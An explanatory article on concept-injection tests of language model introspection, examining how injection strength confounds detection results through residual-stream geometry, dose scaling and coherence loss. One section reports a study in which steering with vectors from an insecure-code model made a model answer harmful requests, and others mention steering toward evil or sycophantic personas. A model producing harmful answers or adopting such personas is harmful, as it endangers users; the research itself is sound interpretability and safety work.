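# Injection Strength as a Confound in Tests of Language Model Introspection

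## How injection experiments measure self-report

Concept injection is a method for testing whether a large language model can report on its own internal state. A researcher takes a pattern of internal activity that represents a known concept, such as bread, adds it to the model's activity while the model runs, and asks the model whether it notices anything. The researcher knows at least one thing that is in the model's internal state, and can check the answer against it. Without the injection, the answer would be weak evidence, because language models learn from text in which people constantly describe their own thoughts, and so can produce a convincing account of their inner workings whether or not it is true.

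The result depends heavily on how strongly the researcher adds the pattern. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of the best-known experiment of this kind, reports that Claude models miss injections below a "sweet spot" of strength and hallucinate or stop making sense above it. Strength is therefore a possible confound, a factor that changes along with the thing under study and could produce the same result by itself. A stronger injection makes the concept more prominent inside the model but also interferes more with whatever the model uses to answer.

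### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately.

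Neither part overwrites the vector. As *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out, each layer adds its two results to what was there before:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is a running total, and its values at a given layer and token are called activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong, Wilson et al., 2025) describes the stream as a communication channel that the model's components share, since each component reads from it and adds its result back.

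After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them. The program then adds that token to the text and repeats the process, so the model's input includes the part of its answer it has already generated.

Since the layers work by addition, a researcher can add something too. If h is the activation vector at some layer and token, and v is a vector that stands for a concept, the injection replaces h with

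h′ = h + αv

where the number α is the injection strength. The later layers read the sum h′, and nothing in it marks which part came from outside. Researchers had used this technique, activation steering, for some years to change what models write about or how they behave. Concept injection uses it to put a question to the model.

### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) ran the experiment on nine Claude models released by his employer, Anthropic. Anthropic had already published the work on its site in October 2025.

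He first needed a vector for each concept. He gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}." with a word such as "bread" in the slot, and recorded the activations on the last token before the answer, the colon in "Assistant:". Much of what a model computes at that point has nothing to do with bread; it has just read a short request and is about to respond. To remove this common part, Lindsey recorded the same position for a list of 100 other words (desks, gondolas, vinegar and so on) and subtracted their average:

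v(bread) = activations for "bread" − average activations for the baseline words

Lindsey made a vector this way for each of 50 words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy and algorithms. It is hard to be sure that each vector represents in the model exactly what the word means to a reader, which Lindsey lists as a limitation.

The test is a short conversation. A researcher first says they can access the model's internals and inject "thoughts" into it, and that half of the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word while the other half will be controls. The model's reply, "Ok.", is scripted. The researcher then begins Trial 1 by asking "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

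Lindsey switched the injection on at the blank line just before "Trial 1" and left it on for the rest of the conversation, including the model's answer. The model therefore processed the explanation of the experiment without the vector, but processed the question and generated its answer with it. He repeated this at layers spaced roughly evenly through each model and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for every combination. He always injected the vector into the same layer it came from.

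Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it affirmed that there was an injected thought, named the concept or something close to it, did not name the concept before claiming to detect an injected thought, and was coherent. A coherent answer was readable, addressed the question and contained no hallucinations.

The rule about order matters because a model can infer the injected concept from its own earlier words, as anyone reading the transcript could. In Golden Gate Claude, an earlier Anthropic demonstration, an injected representation of the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge incessantly. According to Anthropic, the model showed no sign of recognising its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly. Lindsey saw a small version of this when he injected "amphitheaters" into a late layer. The model denied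 detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", broke off, and only then claimed a detection, which counts as a failure under the grading rules.

Claude Opus 4.1 met all the conditions on about 20% of injection trials, or about ten of 50, at its best layer (about two thirds of the way through the model) and strength 2. Strength 4 did roughly as well. This was the best combination in the sweep, so the rate at an arbitrary layer and strength would probably be lower. The production models (those released to customers) gave no false positives in 100 control trials. That result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%, which is still well below 20%.

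### Four criteria for introspective awareness

A model can reach a correct answer in such a trial in several ways, and Lindsey does not count all of them as introspection. His first requirement is accuracy, meaning that the model's description must be true. A model that claims knowledge it lacks fails this requirement. In the injection experiment, the researcher can check accuracy directly because they know the right word.

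The second criterion is grounding, which means that the description must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". This is correct, but the model learned the phrase in training and did not have to use any information about its own architecture to produce it. Injection tests grounding well because the researcher changes the internal state, keeps the prompt fixed and checks whether the report changes.

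The third criterion, internality, requires that the causal influence run inside the model and not through text it has already written. A model would fail this criterion if, for example, it inferred from its own strange earlier replies that a user had jailbroken it, that is, talked it out of its safety training. The inference could be useful, but an outsider could make it too. The grading rule about order is meant to exclude such cases.

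The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is harder to pin down. Lindsey requires the model to have some internal representation of having the thought, in addition to the thought itself. He imagines stimulating a model so that it tends toward the word "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and completes the sentence with "love". The sentence is true, and it depends on the internal state without that influence passing through earlier output. It still fails this criterion because the model registered nothing about itself before producing the word.

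Lindsey asks the model whether there is an injected thought, rather than what it is thinking about, because a vector for bread should make the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious connection to the word "yes". He argues that to get from the concept to "yes", the model must compute something further, such as whether the active concept fits the context. He treats this as indirect evidence and acknowledges that he has not shown the representation itself.

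Researchers disagree about how far the argument goes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the internal state passes a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably and would add a step between the concept and the "yes", but it seems a stretch to say that it monitors its own state. So an extra step, though probably necessary for what Lindsey has in mind, can't be sufficient.

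### Detection, identification and false positives

Lindsey's 20% combines two achievements. Detection means that the model claims an injection took place, and identification means that it names the injected concept. A false positive is a claim of detection on a control trial. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, who repeated the experiment on models with publicly available weights, score these separately:

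| Measure | Answers it counts | Trials it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Those that claim an injection | Injection trials |
| False positive rate | Those that claim an injection | Control trials |
| Introspection rate | Those that claim an injection and name the right concept | Injection trials |
| Forced identification rate | Those that name the right concept | Injection trials where the researchers have already written the "yes" into the model's answer |

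Experiments measure detection separately from identification because identification can be easy. Macar and colleagues point out that if a researcher adds a bread direction in a late layer, it is unsurprising that the model can output "bread". Detection requires the answer to change with the presence of an injection, whatever its content. The two rates can also differ considerably. In Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the detection rate at strength 2 was 10.8% and the introspection rate was 4.6%, with no false positives, so the model did not name the right concept in more than half of its detections.

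A detection rate can only be interpreted alongside the false positive rate. The base version of the same Gemma model, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, claimed a detection on roughly 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials. Its rate on injection trials is therefore not evidence of detection, even though it is about twice that of Opus 4.1. Lindsey also found fairly high false positive rates in base models, and none scored above zero after he subtracted false positives from successes.

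All these measures classify finished answers. A finer measure is the yes-no margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" just before the model answers. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, compute the margin with and without an injection and take the difference. This can reveal a push toward "yes" that is too small to change the model's answer.

Not every study has found the effect. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open-weight models whether something had altered their computation, and none answered better than chance over more than 78,000 measurements. However, he zeroed, scaled or replaced activations, or added noise to them, instead of injecting concepts. A model might respond to a meaningful concept without responding to any of those changes.

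### What a control trial leaves out

A control trial is an injection trial with α set to 0. It works well for exposing a model that says "yes" regardless of whether anything was injected. Ferrara uses his no-intervention runs, which he calls sham runs, for this purpose. A model that always reports a change is right on every intervention run and wrong on every sham run, so it scores at chance.

Unlike a control trial, an injection trial gives the model a concept to report, but the injected vector is also present while the model reads the question and writes its report. Ferrara describes two ways this could produce a report without any self-knowledge. In first-order leakage, the altered state carries through to the logits and directly favours certain words. A model might then write that "something felt unusual about arithmetic" for the same reason that its arithmetic got worse. In probe-encoding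 perturbation, the injection changes how the model takes in the question, so it answers a slightly different question from the one the researcher asked.

Lindsey's protocol leaves room for both because the injection begins before the question and continues to the end of the answer. He found that injection did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, but Hahami and colleagues found that it did in a much smaller model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) instead injects a concept earlier in the conversation and removes the vector before asking about it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the model identified injections in 39.9% of cases, with 0.8% false positives. The model still draws on stored activations that the injection altered, so this design reduces the disturbance but doesn't eliminate it.

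Even a perfect score would be ambiguous. Singh and colleagues observe that when an experiment has only normal and injected trials, the model's state is unusual in every injected trial and in no normal one. A model that detects only the unusual state would therefore score as well as one that detects the tampering. The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is ambiguous in a similar way, because it combines whatever the model detected about the concept with whatever the injection did to the model's reading and answering. Neither is present in the control trials, where α = 0, so researchers can't use those trials to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Raising α until the model answers "yes" probably strengthens both.

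## What injection strength measures

In the formula h′ = h + αv, the strength α only scales the injected vector v. How far the injection moves the model's state also depends on the length of v, the length of the activation h, and how many tokens receive the injection. Two experiments with a strength of 4 can therefore have quite different effects on their models.

The length of a vector, or its norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖v‖. An injection adds a vector of length α‖v‖. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, worked with 500 concept vectors at layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B, and these had an average length of 4,664. Strength 4 therefore added something about 18,700 long. That sounds enormous, but it means little until one knows how long the activations at layer 37 are. The more useful quantity is the relative dose:

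r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

At r = 1, the added vector has the same length as the activation it is added to. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines the same ratio for activation steering, with the average activation length at the layer as the denominator. He reports it alongside α because the scale of the residual stream varies with depth and architecture.

### What a dose does to the original state

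Before an attention or feed-forward component reads the residual stream, the model normalises the vector. Normalisation in effect divides the vector by its own length and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The stream itself keeps its length, but the component receives little information beyond the vector's direction. If an injection doubled the length of h without changing its direction, the next component would get the same input as before.

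What matters to that component, then, is how far the injection turns h. Suppose that v is at right angles to h, so that their dot product is zero. By Pythagoras,

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + α²‖v‖² = ‖h‖²(1 + r²)

The dot product of h and h′ is just ‖h‖², since the injected part contributes nothing to it. The cosine of the angle between the old and new activation is the dot product divided by the two lengths:

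cos(h, h′) = ‖h‖² / (‖h‖ × ‖h‖√(1 + r²)) = 1/√(1 + r²)

When normalisation rescales h′ to the length of the original state, it multiplies the original state's component by the same number. The injected concept's component then has a length of r/√(1 + r²) times that of the original state.

| Relative dose r | Original state after rescaling | Injected concept after rescaling | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
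| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 63° |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 76° |

Raising r from 0.5 to 1 makes the concept considerably larger in the next component's input and shrinks the original state by about a fifth. Raising r from 2 to 4 enlarges the concept by less than a tenth and nearly halves the original state. That state holds whatever the model has computed about the conversation at this token, such as that someone has asked a question and what it is about. When r is already high, a researcher who raises α because the model missed a concept therefore mostly removes context.

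Injection also makes tokens harder to tell apart, because it adds the same vector to each one. If two tokens have activations of equal length at right angles to each other and to v, their cosine similarity after the injection is r²/(1 + r²), which is 0.2 at r = 0.5, 0.5 at r = 1, 0.8 at r = 2 and 0.94 at r = 4. At r = 4, the next layer gets almost the same input for every injected token in the question.

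*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) provides some direct evidence that normalisation limits what an added vector can do. Vectors trained to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. When the researchers trained vectors for each point between layers 24 and 25, the drop in performance largely disappeared once they added the vector after layer 25's first normalisation step. Because this result comes from one pair of layers in one model, it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

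### What the toy model leaves out

The right angle is an assumption. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but activations aren't random. In Gemma 3 27B, where the vectors have 5,376 entries, the cosine between two random directions would typically be within about 0.014 of zero. The concept vectors of Macar and colleagues had cosines with one another that averaged 0.032 but spread by 0.281, about twenty times as much. Some concept vectors probably overlap with the activations they join too. If c is the cosine between h and v, the formula becomes

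cos(h, h′) = (1 + rc)/√(1 + 2rc + r²)

At r = 1, the cosine similarity between the original and modified activations is 0.81 if c is 0.3, 0.71 if c is 0, and 0.59 if c is −0.3. The same injection strength can therefore disturb the activation noticeably more in one context than in another.

The cosine also leaves out everything that happens after the next component. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect of steering on the final logits into the added αv, which the residual connections carry through to the output, and a remainder for all the changes that αv causes along the way. The later layers' outputs may dilute the injected vector, amplify it or partly cancel it.

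Lindsey's injection is not applied to the explanation of the experiment, so later tokens can also use attention to retrieve information from intact activations for that text. The retrieval may go wrong because it starts from a disturbed token, but a cosine of 0.24 at one token does not mean that the model has lost three quarters of the conversation.

The table is best read as describing what one component receives at one token. It doesn't give the dose at which behaviour changes, because that depends on how sensitive the later layers are to this direction. Behaviour does seem to follow the same general shape. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* found that the probability of a steered concept (depression, joy or evil) follows an S-shaped curve as α rises, so it levels off. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured how much steering favoured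 the intended concept over a comparison concept, and found that this peaked at low to intermediate doses and then declined.

### How many tokens receive the vector

A relative dose describes a single token, and studies differ in which tokens they inject. Lindsey injects from the question onward in his main experiment, but at every token for simpler prompts such as "What are you thinking about?" In his test of whether a model can separate a "thought" from a text, he injects only on the tokens of one sentence. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also confines the vector to the words of a sentence, so it reaches the question only through attention. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, follow Lindsey's main protocol in most of their experiments, but in one they stop injecting at the end of the user's turn, so the model writes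 its answer without further injection.

Two injections with the same r are different interventions if they cover different tokens, so r is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens were injected. If the injection continues into the answer, each new token is also disturbed and the model attends to it when generating later ones, so a long answer adds more disturbed tokens than a short one. If the injection stops before the answer, it affects the answer only through attention to earlier tokens.

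Doses can also vary within the span. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports activation lengths in seven models. In the Llama and Qwen models, the lengths were fairly uniform at middle and later layers, except at the first token of the prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, they varied much more at most layers. A fixed αv is a larger dose for a short activation than for a long one, so a single nominal strength may cover a range of doses. This may also be true of the Gemma 3 model that Macar and colleagues used.

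Researchers who express strength as a dose handle this in two ways. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to the length of each token's activation, so r is the same for every token. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* scales it to the typical activation length at the layer, so the added vector has the same length for every token and r varies around its nominal value.

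### Why published strengths don't compare

The best-known injection studies report α itself:

| Model | Strength | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 to 4 | Lindsey's two best strengths out of 1, 2, 4 and 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | The setting with the highest introspection rate for Macar and colleagues, at layer 37 of 62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | The range Lederman and Mahowald swept |
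| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | The part of a sweep from 3 to 11 that Lederman and Mahowald kept after filtering for coherence and detection |

All four injection strengths are multipliers on concept vectors, whose length depends on the model. If Llama's concept vectors are short relative to its activations, an injection at strength 8 in Llama could be as large, relative to those activations, as one at strength 3 in Opus. The higher strengths used in Llama therefore don't show that it needs an injection two or three times as strong as Opus does before it reports anything.

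In Wu and colleagues' work with Qwen3 models of different sizes, the length of the raw steering vector ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation length, with no clear relation to model size. With those ratios, α = 4 would be a relative dose of about 0.5 in one model and 1.1 in another. Reaching r = 1 would take a strength of 8.3 in the first and 3.7 in the second, which is about the gap between Llama and Gemma in the table. Their vectors came from sentences about a concept, not from Lindsey's prompt, so the figures illustrate the problem but can't be used to convert the published strengths.

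Their study also shows how this could lead to a false conclusion. With raw strengths, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, larger Qwen3 models appeared steadily easier to steer. The trend was no longer significant once Wu and colleagues corrected any one of these three choices. With comparable doses and settings chosen on separate concepts, the estimated effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate real trend remains possible. A claim that larger models introspect better would have the same problem if it relied on one shared α. Lindsey avoids most of this problem by comparing models at each one's best layer and strength, but a grid that ends at 8 would still not reach the best strength for a model that needed 10.

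Strengths aren't comparable between layers either. According to *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), raw concept vectors in Gemma 3 27B become about twenty times longer between layers 21 and 41. Lindsey takes each vector from the layer where it will be injected, which helps to the extent that activations grow at the same rate as the vectors. Hahami and colleagues instead scale every concept vector to length 1 before multiplying by α, so α is the absolute length of the injected vector, and the injection gets smaller relative to the activations as they get longer. Under their convention, a strength of 4 adds a vector of length 4, compared with roughly 18,700 in Gemma 3 27B under Lindsey's.

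Several newer introspection studies avoid the problem by scaling the vector to the activations. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, α = 0.2 adds a vector 20% as long as the original activation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also scales strength to the original activation. The α reported in both papers is r, so readers can't compare it with Lindsey's strengths of 2 or 4.

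Lindsey's α does have a meaning within one model and layer. At α = 1, he adds the difference that the word "bread" made to the activation after "Tell me about bread." Strengths of 2 and 4 add two and four times that difference, so the successful injections in Opus 4.1 contained more of the concept than an actual request about it produces, at least as measured at that one token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar unit for traits such as honesty, where α = 1 is the average distance between honest and dishonest responses along the steering direction. Such units measure how unusual an injection is for the concept, whereas r measures how much of the activation it displaces, and a reader would ideally have both.

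### Do longer concept vectors explain detection?

Concepts receive different doses even within one cell of a sweep. The vectors in Gemma 3 27B had lengths of 4,664 ± 982. If that spread is one standard deviation, a vector one deviation above the average delivers about 1.5 times the dose of a vector one deviation below it. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warned that one steering vector can appear to work better than another just because it is longer, and rescaled the vectors to a common length before comparing them.

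Vector length does not seem to explain why Gemma detects some concepts nearly every time and others never. Macar and colleagues found a weak tendency for Gemma to detect concepts with longer vectors less often, with a rank correlation of −0.151 between vector length and detection rate.

They then controlled for how far each vector points along the direction from the average vector of the undetected concepts to that of the detected ones. Longer vectors tended to point less far along this direction (correlation −0.370). With this held constant, the correlation between length and detection became positive, at 0.161. So length may help a little when vectors point equally far along this direction, but it explains very little of the difference in detection between concepts. How far a vector points along this direction correlated with detection at 0.592, and at 0.550 after controlling for length.

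That last figure may partly reflect the method, since the researchers derived the direction from detection rates. An intervention gives better evidence. When they replaced a detected concept's component along the direction with that of an undetected concept, the detection rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and replaced everything else in the vector, the rate fell to 44.4%. Where a vector points clearly affects whether it is detected, and no single direction accounts for all of that effect.

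The correlation is weaker evidence about strength in general. It compares different concepts at one layer and one strength, over a fairly narrow range of lengths, while a sweep from α = 1 to α = 8 changes the length of each vector eightfold. A rank correlation would also miss a relationship in which detection rises with length and then falls, because short vectors are too weak and long ones too disruptive. So the result is evidence against length as the reason Gemma detects garlic and not silk, but it doesn't show that detection is unaffected by injection strength.

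Rescaling all vectors to one length, as Raj does within each layer, would make the injections equal in size. But it would also discard the natural unit of strength, the vector's original length, which may be large because the word changes the model's state a lot. A more common safeguard is to keep the original lengths and compare each concept vector with a norm-matched random vector, a meaningless vector of the same length.

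### Adding, clamping, rotating and swapping

Addition is only one way to put a concept into a model. Other interventions fix a different quantity and let a different one vary.

| Intervention | What it holds constant | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The vector added | The final amount of the concept, and the angle and length of the new activation |
| Clamping | The final amount of the concept | The size of the push |
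| Rotation to a set angle | The length of the activation and its final angle to the concept | How far each token has to turn |
| Swapping | The place the concept occupies in the computation | The size of the change, which depends on how much the two representations differ |

Clamping sets the amount of a concept to a target value. For a direction v̂ of length 1, the amount already present is the dot product of h and v̂, and the researcher adds the difference between the target and that amount. If a token already contains much of the concept, the amount added is small or even negative. Macar and colleagues clamp individual features, which are recurring patterns that a separately trained network has found in the model's feed-forward layers. They set a feature to the value it had in another run and observe what changes downstream.

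Herbster and colleagues compared uniform addition with a selective form of clamping that skips tokens already past a threshold, and with a third method that mirrors a token's value across the threshold. On Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, all three largely restored honesty or compassion under a malicious system prompt, but uniform addition reduced general capability the most. Clamping can also degrade output. When Wu and colleagues clamped a single neuron that responded selectively to a concept, the output got worse and the concept did not appear. Adding a direction spread over many neurons did steer the model.

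Rotation turns the activation toward the concept and keeps its length. Aparin and Gaintseva give a reason to expect this to work. Simple classifiers could recognise truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity about as well from an activation's direction as from the full vector, and did little better than chance from its length alone. But they found that keeping the length exactly fixed could make the output much less fluent. At a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, which corresponds to a relative dose of about 1 in the right-angle case, letting the activation grow by 20% reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the steering effect.

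This is puzzling because the next normalisation step removes the difference in length. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves less room for other information once the concept takes up much of it. Another plausible reason is that addition keeps the original h at full size in the running total, while rotation shrinks it to about 0.7 of that, so whatever later layers add outweighs it more easily. Neither explanation is settled. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same fixed vector to every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

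Rotation does not remove the confound from an introspection test. At a given angle, rotation and addition give the next component the same direction, so they cause the same loss of context.

A swap replaces one representation with another. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes such experiments on Claude. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. The model was already using a representation of an animal or a country at that point in its reasoning, so the rest of the computation could use the replacement.

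That makes swapping a cleaner test of whether a model uses a concept, but it is poorly suited to Lindsey's question. When a researcher asks about an injected thought, the model's state usually contains no comparable concept to replace. If it did, a well-matched swap would leave little out of place for the model to detect.

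## How fluency and task performance fall as strength rises

A strong injection leaves later layers with less of the model's original state, and as strength rises, the model's writing eventually gets worse. Lindsey's examples range from answers that look the same as those on control trials to text that makes no sense.

### From denial to garbled text

At low strengths, the model usually denies detecting an injected concept. Lindsey suggests that some of these injections may be too weak for the model to notice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model fails to report some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others.

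In another kind of denial, the model says it detects no injected thought, but the concept clearly affects its wording. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey lists this failure separately and doesn't tie it to low strengths, so it may not be a stage that every concept passes through as strength rises, before the model reports it.

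The strength that produces a successful report varies by concept. Above the best range of 2 to 4, the concept starts to dominate the model's answers. With "poetry" injected, the model began "I find poetry as a living breath" and failed to address the question. With "dust", it wrote of "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if it could see one. Some answers at these strengths also confuse who is speaking. At still higher strengths, the model often produces garbled text.

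The dust and poetry answers are still grammatical English, so as strength rises, the model can stop responding sensibly to the question well before it loses the ability to write a sentence.

Lindsey found a similar effect on questions unrelated to introspection. He injected the same vectors while Opus 4.1 answered 20 questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether Australia is larger than Asia. The model mentioned the injected concept more often as strength rose, and at sufficiently high strengths its answers were incoherent and neither yes nor no. This did not happen at strength 2.

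### How quickly coherence collapses

Steering studies have measured this decline. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and computed the average difference between its activations and the original model's. They then added this difference to the first 16 of the original model's 64 layers at once and gave it 313 harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer for coherence from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as a pass.

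| Strength α | Coherent answers out of 313 | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 |
| 2.5 | At least 117 | Not stated |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 |

The figure for α = 2.5 is a minimum because it counts only coherent harmful answers and leaves out any coherent refusals. Raising α by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3, therefore eliminated nearly half of the coherent answers, and possibly more. For one of the requests, the output at α = 3 began with the same formatting tag four times in a row. At α = 5, it began with a line-break tag and end-of-text markers.

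Cao and colleagues mainly studied how often the steered model gave harmful answers. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent peaked at 37% at α = 2.5 and fell to zero at α = 5. They warn against reading that drop as a return to safe behaviour, because at that strength the model had almost stopped producing answers. The same caution applies to an introspection test in which detection falls at high strength, because a model that can't form an answer can't report an injection even if it registered one internally.

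The suddenness of the collapse is a little surprising, because the angle by which an injection turns an activation changes smoothly with α. One possible reason is that errors accumulate over the course of an answer. Suppose that at each token the model has a probability ε of going off track, and that it never recovers. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays on track is then

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Lindsey samples 100 tokens in his main experiment. The chance of generating that many without an error is 90% if the per-token error rate ε is 0.1%, 37% if ε is 1% and 5% if ε is 3%. A five-token answer would still have an 86% chance at ε = 3%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent and models sometimes recover. But they suggest that a long answer can become incoherent at a strength that would leave a one-word answer intact.

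### What a stronger effect costs

The intended effect of steering and the damage it causes grow at different rates. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to write a question about a given topic and steered it at one middle layer to control which of seven kinds of question it wrote, including questions about causes, consequences and evidence. A grader decided which kind each output belonged to, and separately scored its fluency and format from 0 to 5. Morise's congruence score is the share of outputs that matched the intended kind.

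For most kinds of question, raising α at first improved congruence, and fluency fell only at larger strengths. Steering toward questions about consequences reached a congruence of 0.97 with an average fluency above 4.5. For questions about causes, congruence reached about 0.7 at best, but only 0.44 among the settings that kept average fluency at 4.5 or higher. Much of the apparent success therefore came at strengths that were already damaging the output.

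Fluency also started to fall at smaller values of α for questions about causes and evidence. Morise suggests that the unsteered model may be less likely to ask such questions, so steering has to push it further from its usual behaviour. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar asymmetry when steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas, such as evil, sycophantic and humorous. Coherence fell earlier and more steeply when steering toward a persona than toward neutral behaviour.

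Neither study injected single concepts into a conversation about introspection. But the concepts injected in introspection tests are deliberately unrelated to the conversation, so injecting them seems more like the cases where the model's output got much worse than those where it got only slightly worse.

### The layer and the place within it

The strength at which coherence collapses depends on where the vector is added. When Cao and colleagues added insecure-code vectors at α = 3 to layers 22 to 25 only, at least 105 of the 313 answers were coherent, compared with 63 for layers 0 to 15. All 313 were coherent when they added vectors from a model trained on secure code to layers 22 to 25 at the same strength. The runs differ in the vectors, the depth of the layers and the number of layers, so we can't tell which matters most. They do show that α = 3 alone is a poor guide to whether the output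 will be readable, especially in Lindsey's experiment, where the model receives one added vector per token instead of four or sixteen.

Morise's results in Gemma 2 9B come closer to isolating the effect of the layer. At settings with an average fluency of at least 4.9, steering toward questions about evidence succeeded in 76% of cases at layer 20 and 99.5% at layer 31. For questions about scope, the best rates were 64% and 92.5%. Steering toward the other five kinds of question worked about equally well at both layers, so how much the layer matters depends on what the vector is meant to produce.

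The injection point within a layer also affects coherence. Izawa and colleagues compared five options and found that coherence fell most steeply when they added the vector to the residual stream after the feed-forward part. It usually fell least when they steered only three attention heads, which are small units within the attention part of a layer. They averaged the persona score (out of 100) that each option could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 17.8 for the residual stream and 60.7 for the three heads.

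Izawa and colleagues blame noise in the residual stream. Adding a fixed vector can't directly amplify what is already in the stream, so the noise would have to be in the vector itself. This is plausible because a vector made by subtracting average activations keeps every difference between the two sets of examples, including irrelevant ones, and a higher α multiplies all of them. Lindsey's concept vectors, which he also injects into the residual stream, could have the same problem. But the three heads seem to be specific to persona and style, so they would probably be the wrong place to inject a concept like "bread".

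### How researchers measure coherence

Most of these studies use another language model to grade the output, which makes it possible to score thousands of answers, but the grading criteria differ. Lindsey's grader rejects answers that contain hallucinations. Cao and colleagues' grader scores relevance and a lack of obvious confusion, so a clear refusal and a well-written harmful answer can both score highly, and factual errors don't count. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, adapted a five-point scale for written work that puts more weight on organisation and flow. The claim about a speck of dust should fail Lindsey's test, because there was no dust, but it might do reasonably well on a scale that mostly measures how coherent the text is.

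Perplexity avoids the need for a grader. Izawa and colleagues feed the steered model's answer back into the same model without steering, and record the probability p that it assigns to each of the N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Higher values mean the text is less likely under the unsteered model. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is repeatable, but likely text is not necessarily sensible. A phrase repeated over and over is easy to predict and can have a low perplexity, while a good joke may have a high one.

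The third option is to run a standard benchmark on the steered model. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. Izawa and colleagues compared all of these measures as they increased the steering strength:

| Measure | What happened as strength rose |
|---|---|
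| Grader's coherence score | Collapsed, earlier and more steeply toward a persona than away from it |
| Perplexity | Worsened about equally in both directions in Qwen2.5-7B; broadly followed coherence in Llama 3.1 8B |
| IFEval | Declined modestly, while coherence collapsed at smaller strengths |
| MMLU | Changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even after coherence had collapsed |

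A researcher who used perplexity or IFEval to choose a maximum strength could therefore include settings at which the answers had already broken down. With MMLU, the researcher would have had almost no warning of this.

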